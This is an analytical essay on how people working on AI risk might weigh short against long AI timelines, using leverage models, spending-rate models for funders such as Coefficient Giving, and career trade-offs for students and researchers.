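A result above 1 means preparing for early arrival is worth more. Whether we assume total work will grow tenfold or twofold affects the result more than whose forecast we use, though the right assumption depends partly on the forecast. Much of Kokotajlo's "later" probability falls in the presidential term after this one, by which time total work may only have doubled or quadrupled. Half of Ord's probability lies beyond 2038, which leaves time for far more than a tenfold increase. Ord could therefore have a stronger reason than Kokotajlo to do direct work for early arrival, because so many people would have time to prepare for the later dates.

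### What avoiding takeover is worth

Cotton-Barratt compared the chances of averting a catastrophe but assumed that averting it was equally valuable whenever AI arrived. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, drops that assumption. It compares three dates for full automation of AI R&D: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, it estimates leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AI arrives then, and sets aside how likely the date is.

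Suppose *s* is the chance of avoiding AI takeover and *f* is the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. The expected value is *s* × *f*. Reducing takeover risk raises *s*, and the gain is that increase multiplied by *f*. Improving the future in other ways, such as by preventing a coup, raises *f*, and the gain is that increase multiplied by *s*. The benefit of working on either problem therefore depends on how the other turns out, so preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator seizes power the following year.

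To estimate *f*, Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities, all conditional on avoiding takeover. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. "Good-enough values" means that enough people with influence hold values that would lead somewhere very good after careful reflection. The last probability covers failures of that reflection, such as locking in a view too early, and cases where people with different values fail to strike bargains.

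| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
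| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both found 2035 the best date. Taylor's reasoning about power shows why the middle date can be best. If AI arrives in 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a lead large enough to dominate every rival, and a 22% risk of a coup if it gets that lead. By 2035 these fall to 55% and 10%, because slower progress gives institutions time to prepare. China's chance of such a lead rises from 10% in 2027 to 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and she puts the risk of extreme concentration of power under Chinese dominance at about half. Between 2027 and 2035, the risk from American dominance therefore falls from about 19% to 5.5%, while the risk from Chinese dominance rises from 5% to 15%. By 2045 the Chinese risk is much larger than the American one.

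The value for 2035 divided by the value for 2027 is 1.29 on Taylor's figures and 1.54 on MacAskill's. If the two scenarios are equally likely, a person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least about 1.3 points in 2027 on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. If they consider the 2027 scenario half as likely as the 2035 one, they would need to cut it by about 2.6 or 3.1 points.

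The effect of these thresholds is small compared with the uncertainty in Cotton-Barratt's model, and Forethought's correction changes the decision only when it was already close. Valuing an early success at only 65% to 78% of a later one would lower the 5.8 in the Kokotajlo row to about 4, which still favours early arrival, but would lower the 1.2 to about 0.8 or 0.9, which does not.

### Why Forethought's ranking could flip

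Taylor and MacAskill warn that they could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They at first expected longer timelines to be better, because a 2027 arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds after considering China's growing influence. They see their main contribution as the point that the calculation should include the value of the future.

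The table supports their caution, because most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two probabilities about values and reflection, which both authors found hard to justify. If Taylor used her 2035 figures for those two probabilities in 2027 as well, her value for 2027 would rise from 0.21 to 0.26, compared with 0.27 for 2035. The same change would raise MacAskill's from 0.044 to 0.064, compared with 0.068 for 2035. Taylor's four percentages for 2045 also multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 shown in the table. Correcting this would reduce her estimate of the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

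MacAskill and Taylor both rank 2035 first, but they disagree widely about how good the future is likely to be. Taylor's value for 2027 is nearly five times MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill thinks so few sets of values are good enough. Their agreement on the ranking is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently, since they worked on the note together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of his arguments. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would do less damage than they do, or that American institutions would handle power worse, could reasonably rank the dates differently.

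Forethought's advice therefore varies with the person and the work. It suggests that researchers and policy specialists who already know the subject and can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI arrives soon. It suggests that funders look closer to 2035, because a field can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. For work on improving the future rather than preventing takeover, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour 2045. They expect that by then a larger safety field, more knowledge and slower AI progress will make humanity more likely to avoid takeover, so improvements to the future would be less likely to be wasted.

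There is, however, one argument that early arrival would lower the risk of AI takeover. Today's AI systems acquire a detailed understanding of human values by learning from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align. It would be harder to teach those values to a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. If transformative AI arrives soon, it will probably come from today's methods, but that is less certain if it arrives in 2045. Taylor and MacAskill take this argument seriously but still think longer timelines are safer overall.

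### Counting decisions instead of arrival dates

The more recent *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) proposes planning around the dates of the decisions that will shape how AI turns out, rather than the date transformative AI arrives. People will make some of these decisions before transformative AI exists and others afterwards, when they decide how to use it. The proposal uses rough figures from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put 15% of these decisions' importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that.

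The next step is to weight each period by leverage, using multipliers of 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036 and one-third afterwards. Rescaled to 100%, the results are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The period before 2029, which had the smallest share of important decisions, now has nearly half the weight. In an example about a career in policy, this is enough to make a two-year master's degree a worse choice than starting work at once.

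The factor of 3 causes most of that shift. If people had the same leverage before 2029 as in the years up to 2036, the first period would get about 20% instead of 44%. The multipliers come from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a funder's 2024 internal survey, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. Both this survey and Cotton-Barratt's collected specialists' guesses, and nobody has tested how accurate those guesses are.

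### Neglect, predictability and changing course

These models already include two common arguments for focusing on early arrival. One is that the problem is more neglected now than it will be later, which Cotton-Barratt accounts for through the total amount of work. The other is that people can predict the near future better and so choose more useful projects, which he accounts for through relevance. Anyone who multiplies by his ratios and then adds a bonus for neglect or predictability is counting the same factor twice.

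It is easier now than in 2015 to judge how predictable the world will be when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, the leading companies, the main technology and the American president will probably be the same as today. Ord's essay for Forethought describes how much could change by 2035. A financial crash might have bankrupted today's leading companies. American export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, or China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its main source of chips. Unemployment above 10% could have transformed public opinion about AI. Work that depends on present conditions, such as a close relationship with one company, would then lose much of its value.

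Another argument for planning around early arrival is that such a plan is easier to change if the forecast is wrong. Someone who follows it can switch to a longer plan if transformative AI doesn't come early, but someone three years into a ten-year plan when it arrives can't start over. Supporters add that work for short timelines often remains useful, for instance by training researchers who can move on to other problems.

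Suppose someone spends two years on quick work before starting a slow project that takes ten years. The slow project then finishes in year 12 instead of year 10. Interpolating between the points of Ord's forecast, we can estimate that its chance of finishing before transformative AI falls from about 59% to 50%, so it loses roughly 15% of its expected value. That loss is acceptable if the quick work is good. But someone who finds the next two years equally urgent each time they are due to switch will never start the slow project. The argument from flexibility holds only for people who do change course, and some projects, such as building a movement, can't be rushed at the end.

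People who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI have a reason to plan for longer timelines, since they may expect better results from a later administration. This lowers the value of lobbying based on early arrival, but has less effect on technical research or on safety work inside a company. Political support for regulation could also rise or fall. Ord suggested in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters, but he expects people who warned about AI to lose credibility if many years pass without the changes they described.

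### Why optimists and pessimists may aim at different dates

Two people with the same timelines can disagree about which date to focus on, because extra work usually helps most when success is in doubt. A little more work makes little difference to a project that is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. A standard model of this is an S-shaped curve, on which a small amount of extra work raises the chance of success *s* by an amount proportional to *s* × (1 − *s*). The same work raises *s* about five times as much when *s* is 50% as when it is 5% or 95%.

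An optimist might expect humanity to avoid takeover with 70% probability if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late, so that most of the danger comes from AI arriving before anyone is ready. The formula gives 0.21 for early arrival and 0.05 for late arrival, so effort is worth about four times as much if AI comes early. A pessimist might put the chances at 5% if AI comes early and 40% if it comes late. The formula then gives 0.05 and 0.24, so effort is worth about five times as much if AI comes late.

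Pessimists sometimes call their version "playing to your outs", after losing card players who plan around the few cards that could still save them. This is sensible as long as the pessimist also accounts for how unlikely the hopeful scenario is. If the pessimist in this example gave late arrival only a 10% chance, preparing for it would score 0.024 and preparing for early arrival 0.043. Early arrival would still deserve more effort, even though it has a poor chance of going well. MIRI's leaders responded to their pessimism differently, by seeking an international halt to make late arrival more likely.

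This disagreement is hard to settle with better forecasts of when AI will arrive. People who agree on timelines can still rank the dates to plan for in opposite orders if their estimates of takeover risk differ, and experts disagree about that risk at least as much as about timelines.

### Hedging against early arrival or betting on it

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord distinguished two ways of favouring early dates. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant, because society will be least prepared for it. Betting means planning as though AI will come early and neglecting the other possibilities. He strongly recommended that governments, academics and civil society hedge more. He thought people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly and might even have begun to bet on early arrival.

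Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption can give a rough idea of how large a hedge should be. Suppose today's specialists have 100 units of direct work to divide between early and late arrival, early arrival has a 20% chance, and the work is equally relevant to both cases. If nobody else will work on the problem, the best split matches the probabilities, with 20 units for early arrival and 80 for late. If future workers will add 100 units to the late case, the best split for today's specialists becomes 40 and 60, since others will cover part of the late case. If future workers will add 400 units, the best split puts all 100 of today's units into early arrival.

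That last allocation can be the right choice for the field as a whole, though an outside observer would probably call it a bet. It fails if the future workers never come, and that depends partly on whether someone recruits and trains them now. Ord's worry applies most strongly here, because specialists who all do urgent research may be relying on a later generation that nobody is preparing.

Ord's criticism of specialists is plausible but unproven, because nobody seems to have measured how the field divides its work. Ord said he wasn't sure of the division himself. He based his view on seeing many more pleas for work on very short timelines than for work on long ones, which is weak evidence of what people actually work on. However, tlevin thinks the field's actual allocation may not be far from the 44% that the leverage-weighted figures suggest.

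Ord has firmer grounds for his criticism of governments. In July 2026 he told Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that governments' neglect of early arrival was a bigger mistake than his colleagues' overconfidence about it. Wiblin replied that even officials who expect AI soon seem to change almost nothing as a result. Ord compared the situation to a town beside a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor has no right to pick whichever forecast is more convenient. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early, and it should also start building earthworks, which would divert the lava if there are ten years to finish them. A European alternative to American AI is like the earthworks. It would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it were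 ten years away.

Betting also carries a risk that none of the models include. If specialists tell the public to expect transformative AI by a certain year and it does not come, they may find it harder to get people to take later dates seriously. Cotton-Barratt raised this concern in 2015 but thought it manageable. Ord expects this problem in 2027 in particular, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. He also worries that people who expect AI soon will give up their principles to please whichever politicians or companies are currently powerful. Those compromises would look especially bad if other people were in charge when transformative AI arrived.

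### Choosing actions that work on any timeline

Some people think attention to dates is a distraction. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI models. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that the danger had been clear for at least two years and that people should choose actions that make sense whether AI comes early or late. In her view, a plan that needs revising after each new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She had seen people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. They had treated the median date as a deadline, ignoring the good a project does along the way and the possibility that AI comes later.

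Later changes in forecasts support her on this point. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) described recording a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year, and finding that opinion was shifting back by the time he published it. Anyone who had rebuilt their plans around the longer dates would have had to revise them again within months.

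Critics who replied to Elmore mostly agreed that people should plan for a range of dates and shouldn't react to every update. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines for a general audience, said it was a mistake to change plans from month to month, but that the large shift between 2022 and 2024 had given many people good reason to reconsider theirs. David Manheim thought the difference between five and seven years didn't matter for policy, because a government facing mass unemployment or an existential risk would need the same laws either way.

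The direct-work model helps identify which timeline updates should change plans. If later arrival allows ten times as much work and today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, the early scenario is the better target if its probability exceeds about 6%. A forecaster who moves from 28% to 50% then has no reason to change plans. If later arrival allows only twice as much work, the threshold rises to 25%, and a small downward revision to Kokotajlo's 28% could reverse the choice. A timeline update is therefore worth acting on when the decision was already close, which will not be the case for most updates.

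Even a policy that would be good on any timeline needs supporters, and campaigners have to decide whom to win over. *Timelines to what?* pointed out in reply to Elmore that political strategy depends on whether the present American administration will make the most important decisions, and that public statements made in 2025 are worth more if the decision-makers will still remember them. Another critic noted that someone who expects transformative AI by January 2029 should learn to persuade Republicans, while on longer timelines Democrats have roughly an even chance of holding the presidency. Elmore doubted that forecasts were a good way to persuade politicians or the public, because they cause panic and invite quibbling about dates. She wanted campaigners to build popular support first and expected politicians to become more receptive as it grew, which is reasonable if there is enough time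 for public opinion to change.

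## How should funders and individuals spread their money and careers over time?

Once people have settled which arrival dates to plan for, they must still decide how quickly to use their money and time. A foundation can give its money away this year, or invest it and give more later. A student can start work now, or spend several years becoming better at it first. Waiting lets money and skills grow, but transformative AI may arrive before they are used.

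### The case for saving

Patient philanthropy is the view that donors who care about future people as much as present ones should often invest their money rather than give it away now. The economist Philip Trammell worked out much of the mathematics. A million dollars earning 5% a year after inflation becomes about $11 million in 50 years and $130 million in 100. Meanwhile, a patient donor can leave many of today's needs to less patient donors.

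How fast a patient donor should give depends on the discount rate, the rate at which good done later counts for less. In the simplest version of the theory, doubling a year's spending always adds the same amount of good, so the best share to give away each year equals the discount rate, whatever the investments earn. Patient donors don't discount the welfare of future people, so their rate covers only the risk that the money is lost or becomes useless. If that risk is 1% a year, they should give away 1% of their money each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) cites earlier estimates of just over 1% for the effective altruism movement.

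Short timelines raise that rate. If transformative AI would make saved money useless, the yearly chance of its arrival should be added to the discount rate. Adding Ord's figure of roughly 4% a year gives a spending rate of about 5%, and adding Kokotajlo's 16% gives about 17%. A donor who doesn't discount the welfare of future people can still have good reason to give quickly.

Michael Dickens built a model to check this reasoning in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In the model, a donor decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest, without knowing when AGI will come or how much research it will take to make it safe. Everyone dies if the research falls short; otherwise, the donor can spend whatever money is left. With a median AGI arrival date of 2050, the best plan was to spend up to 3% a year. With a median of ten years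 away, it was to spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. With a median of 100 years away, it was to spend nothing for the first 50. Dickens didn't trust the exact figures, but thought they showed that the intuition didn't simply come from misunderstanding compound growth.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer treated the problem in more detail. They imagined one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion at the start. Each year the funder divides spending between research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the funder's control over how others develop AI, whether through personal connections or through laws. Whatever the funder doesn't spend keeps growing, at 20% a year to begin with and 8.5% eventually:

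change in money = growth rate × money − research spending − influence spending.

Spending has steeply diminishing returns. New research rises with the research budget to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget produces 1.23 times as much research. For influence the power is 0.2, so doubling the budget produces 1.15 times as much. A funder who spends everything in one year therefore wastes most of it. Influence also loses half its value in about 2.8 years, because the developers the funder knows may fall behind others, and it gets more expensive as more people compete for it. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 40% less influence in 2022 than in 2015, and that the price would eventually reach 50 times its 2015 level.

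Research and influence together make up preparedness:

preparedness = [γ × research^ρ + (1 − γ) × influence^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ is how easily research and influence over AI developers can replace each other. They are perfect substitutes when ρ is 1, while the scarcer one limits the total when ρ is very negative. Cook set ρ to 0.3, on the view that the problem is mainly technical but nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

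Preparedness then determines the chance that things go well if AGI arrives:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−*l* × (preparedness − S₀))].

As on the S-shaped curve described earlier, extra preparedness helps most in the middle. The curve passes 50% when preparedness reaches S₀ and is steeper when *l* is larger. The model then multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, and adds up the results. It discounts later years by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might happen first. This total, a discounted chance of success, is the model's "utility", and a computer searches for the spending schedule that maximizes it.

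The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much higher utility is than if the funder spent a steady 4% a year. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success, respectively, if AGI had arrived immediately.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
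| Easy | 25% (38% higher) | 18% (18% higher) | 15% (12% higher) |
| Medium | 30% (39% higher) | 12% (15% higher) | 10% (12% higher) |
| Hard | 35% (12% higher) | 8% (6% higher) | 5–6.5% (2% higher) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders at the time were spending at most 3% per year of the money they meant for AI risk. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion was meant for that purpose.

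The hard cases have both the highest and the lowest spending rates, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder near the bottom of the curve who expects AGI in eight years has to spend quickly to reach the steep part, but with 28 years to go, the same funder does better to let the money grow first. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the best schedule is barely better than spending 4%, so a funder who believes in that case loses little by getting the rate wrong.

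Dickens recommended spending 5% a year for a median date about ten years away, while Cook and Corlouer recommended 25% to 35% for a median date eight years away. Much of this difference is probably because Dickens's donor values leftover money and Cook and Corlouer's funder doesn't. In an earlier draft of his model, Dickens also gave leftover money no value, and he recommended spending a much larger share each decade, in some conditions all of the money. A foundation that also pays for malaria treatment has another use for leftover money, so it should probably choose a rate below Cook and Corlouer's.

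### Certain warning, and an error in the units

Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI when the funder is certain it is coming. If the funder could spend 10% of the remaining money during a six-month warning, utility rose by 36%. With a one-year warning and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning made it better to spend faster beforehand. Whether anyone will get such a warning is a separate question, and Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder would recognise it.

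These two figures are among the weakest in the paper. A commenter noticed that the value of spending after the alarm, compared with before, depends on the units in which the model counts money. Cook raised research spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 during it. If $100 million is entered as 100 (in millions), the results are 4.0 and 1.3, so research money seems about a third as productive during the alarm. If it is entered as 0.1 (in billions), the results are 0.50 and 0.89, so the same money seems nearly twice as productive. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so they don't have this problem. The objection doesn't affect the table above, but the 36% and 56% need recalculating.

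### How much of the result survives

The model needs about 40 inputs. Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was the assumption that the funder pays for all safety research. Universities and AI companies also do safety research, and if they do enough of it, the timing of one funder's spending hardly matters. The model also assumes that influence can't delay AGI and that a dollar always buys research on the same terms.

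Another objection was that no single funder controls the money. If several funders respond to one another, the problem becomes one of game theory, and a funder who expects others to spend heavily now might do better to save. Cook accepted this but thought that treating funders as a single actor was a good enough approximation, since the people funding work on AI risk share a goal.

Other readers asked whether the field could use so much money. One suspected that spending much more might do harm by giving the movement a reputation for extravagance, or that funders were already backing every project that seemed worthwhile. In the model, however, there is always another project to fund, though a less useful one.

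The model's starting figures were also out of date almost immediately. Cook and Corlouer put the wealth behind effective altruism at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They published in October 2022, and FTX collapsed in November. Because the model assumes smooth growth, it leaves out the risk that money held for later will be lost, which is greater when most of it is in one business.

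Later that November, Cook replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and allowed investments to lose value. The best fixed spending rate was now 4% to 6% a year, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards if the funder could change it once. He warned that these results used few random samples. They still support spending more than 3% a year, but far less than the headline figure of 35%. They are also the better guide for funders, because nobody knows whether safety is easy or hard.

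### What a better forecast is worth

A funder could also pay for better forecasts before choosing how fast to spend. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the same model to calculate the value of such forecasts, which is the gain from switching to the spending schedule that suits the funder's new beliefs. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, with a medium one, with a median of 2039.

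Utility hardly changed when the funder's credence in the short timeline moved by less than ten percentage points. Even a move from 40% to 60% made little difference, because the best schedule for a roughly undecided funder is already a compromise. Confident errors reduced utility far more, and correcting one could add about as much utility as raising the whole community's spending from its actual rate to the best one.

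Cook's post gives conflicting answers about whether it is worse to be wrongly confident in short timelines or in longer ones. According to its summary, a funder who is nearly certain of medium timelines gains 40% by switching to short ones, while a funder making the opposite switch gains 20%. On those figures, it is worse to be wrongly sure that AI is far away. But the discussion section finds larger gains for people who are very confident in short timelines, and concludes that they have the most to learn from further work on forecasts. Both statements might be true if they concern different cases, since the discussion finds the largest gains when safety is hard, while the main worked examples assume medium difficulty. But the discussion doesn't limit its general claim to hard cases.

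The evidence therefore supports the size of these gains better than their direction. A funder who expects AI too early runs out of money before it arrives, and one who expects it too late has spent too little by the time it does. Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly the unspent money would have grown and how much preparation success requires. In 2022 the disagreement had little practical effect, because funders were spending less than even medium timelines justified.

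### What funders spend now

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its public statements in 2025 and 2026 show it steadily shifting toward spending sooner.

In March 2025, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, admitted in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the organisation should have increased its spending on technical safety research sooner. It spent roughly $50 million in 2024 (Berger, 2025). He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants. The organisation had also been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more useful, since researchers could now test predictions that had been theoretical. It was still an open question whether Good Ventures should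 spend "significantly faster".

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and technical safety grants had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger wrote that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had. But he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might do more good by building new organisations that could use funding in 2027 and 2028.

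Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building the field, with over $1 billion planned for 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One of its teams now plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the others hedge across a range of dates. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation.

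To compare this spending with the models, it has to be expressed as a share of assets, and that share depends on how much of the couple's money is meant for AI. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put their fortune at about $10 billion, with another $10 billion in the foundation. She reported that they gave more than $600 million to all causes in 2025, or about 3% of the combined amount. The table divides Coefficient Giving's AI commitments by three possible totals. The middle total counts half of the money, because AI made up about half of Coefficient Giving's giving in 2026, when it was on track to give away $2 billion according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The last total counts one sixth, as Cook and Corlouer assumed.

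| Share of the $20 billion counted as AI money | Rate in 2025 ($351 million) | Rate in 2026 ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8% | 5% |
| Half | 3.5% | 10% |
| One sixth | 10.5% | 30% |

These rates are rough because the fortune's value changes with the stock market, some of the 2025 money came from other donors, and many of the commitments cover two or three years of spending. But whichever of the three totals is used, the 2026 rate is within or above the 4% to 6% range that Cook's simulation supported. It was reasonable in 2022 to complain that the largest funder was hoarding its money, but that complaint is hard to defend now.

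Other funders are speeding up as well. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists expected AI safety giving for 2026 that adds up to about $1.8 billion, compared with roughly $550 million in 2025. Its forecasts include increases from $60 million to $350 million at Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, and from nothing to $250 million at the OpenAI Foundation. Some of this money is counted twice, and the Longview estimate assumes that the second half of the year matches the first.

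### Why the money may still arrive late

Deciding to spend faster doesn't by itself produce good projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 appeal for applicants to Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit unspent for another year. One commenter doubted this, naming five well-known organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some wanted money from other donors to stay independent, some could spend more but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, and others were waiting for busy staff to review them.

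When a funder spends early in Cook and Corlouer's model, it buys research directly. In practice, because of this bottleneck, someone must first hire grantmakers, find founders and give organisations time to grow. The training programme MATS began in 2019 with five fellows and a $250,000 grant. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving. If the funder had saved that $250,000 until 2025, it would have had somewhat more money but no programme of that size to give it to. However, the funder chose to describe a success, and most small grants from 2019 won't have grown like this.

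Much more philanthropic money may become available. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, all causes together would receive nearly $40 billion annually. Relying on this money would be risky because it depends on the listings and the market, and an Anthropic employee has pointed out that the founders' pledges to give aren't legally binding.

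Existing funders have a reason to spend now because richer funders may follow them. If money will be plentiful in 2028, a dollar saved until then will add little to the total, while a dollar spent today can build the organisations that will use the later money. Coefficient Giving says that for this reason resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years. Cook and Corlouer doubted that including new donors would change their recommendations much, but the new money now expected is many times larger than the fund they modelled. Forethought's advice that funders look closer to 2035 is consistent with this reasoning only if funders also pay early for the people and institutions that will be needed to use later money.

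Waiting for evidence can also do harm, and Tuna's clearest example comes from outside AI. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she regrets that her foundation decided to wait for more data after identifying lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019. Lead damages children's brains irreversibly, so later grants could not make up for the delay. The case against waiting is less clear for AI safety research before 2024. Berger was disappointed with the early technical grants, which suggests that some of the waiting he now regrets was a reasonable response to what the money was achieving at the time.

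### Degrees, books and other slow work

People can't save their working hours as they can save money, but they can spend them on becoming more capable or recruiting others. Dickens replaced money with labour in his model, assuming that the field had 1% of the labour it needed and that recruiting and training returned 20% a year. With a median arrival date of 2050, the model's recommended plan included no direct research until 2050, which is a good reason not to take the plan literally.

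Cook and Corlouer's second model suits individuals and teams better. It starts with a stock of capacity, such as skills, people and trust, which grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. People can "crunch", which means using up capacity to produce work that helps at once but keeps only 37% of its value after a year. If the median arrival date is 2030, the best plan in the model uses 5% to 10% of capacity a year on crunching. For 2040 or 2050, it uses no more than about 3%. However, the plan also puts the heaviest crunching after the single most likely arrival date, which one reader thought might be grounds for rejecting the model. Much real work also doesn't fit the model's split between building capacity and using it up, since people often learn most by doing urgent projects.

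Ord offers a simpler way to think about slow work. He estimates that a five-year book project keeps 80% of its value. He had hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might come too soon. After it was published, he assumed there was no time for another book, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. In his essay for Forethought, he applies the same reasoning to doctorates, major career changes and climbing the ranks of a government. A 20% loss seldom changes which option is best, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

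The same arithmetic can tell a student whether to finish a degree. Suppose the yearly chance of arrival is constant and work counts only until AI arrives. Finishing is then worthwhile if it makes each later year of work more valuable by a factor of at least

1 ÷ (chance that AI has not arrived by graduation).

| Time left to study | Factor needed on Ord's forecast | Factor needed on Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast |
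|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 1.25 | 2.4 |

Someone a year from graduating should usually finish even on Kokotajlo's forecast, because a degree that opens jobs in government or research could easily make their work 20% more valuable. Starting a five-year doctorate is much harder to justify on his forecast but fairly easy to justify on Ord's. Kokotajlo's timelines have shortened since, which raises the factors in his column. The factors are lower after accounting for the useful research doctoral students can do before they graduate, and for the long tail of late dates in both forecasts, which would give a better-trained person decades to work.

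But AI safety is still neglected, so direct work is probably worth more now than it will be once the field is larger. If an hour of direct work today is worth twice an hour in five years, then under Ord's forecast, a five-year project has to be about 2.5 times as good as the alternative, rather than 1.25 times.

### Advice on skills and leaving early

Published advice differs on how much experience people need. *Timelines to what?* favoured starting policy work at once over a two-year master's degree. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* drew a complaint that grantmaking roles really required six or more years of work experience. A member of one of the hiring teams replied in the comments that generalist roles often suit people straight out of university, and named four colleagues as examples. Another reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. The team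 member also said the team could take only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers.

Students should find out which account applies to them before they give up a place. They can apply for jobs and fellowships while still enrolled, and if they are rejected they lose only the time spent applying. The odds are poor, with MATS accepting 4–7% of its applicants. Coefficient Giving directs newcomers to courses from BlueDot Impact and to the resources of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and invites people who are ready to start something to apply for funding.

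How easily someone can reverse a career choice matters as much as the forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. A student who takes a year's leave to try a job can return if AI is slower than expected or the work doesn't suit them. Dropping out may mean losing a scholarship, a visa or a supervisor. Economists call the benefit of keeping choices open "option value", and here it favours a trial period over dropping out.

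Burning out is like spending all of one's capital at once. Someone who works at an unsustainable pace for two years may produce more in that time, but if AI hasn't arrived by then, they will have lost their health and the skills they would otherwise have gained. Ord's forecast gives about a 90% chance that AI won't have arrived after two years, and even Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast gives about 70%, so a plan that works only if AI arrives within two years is a poor bet on either forecast.

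### A student and a laboratory employee

As a rough rule, people should keep investing in themselves as long as this raises the value of their future work by a larger percentage each year than the chance that transformative AI arrives that year. Suppose a second-year student and a safety researcher at a leading AI company both put that chance at 10%. The student's skills might improve by 30% a year, so the student should mostly keep learning. The researcher might improve by only 5% a year through further training, and so should mostly do direct work.

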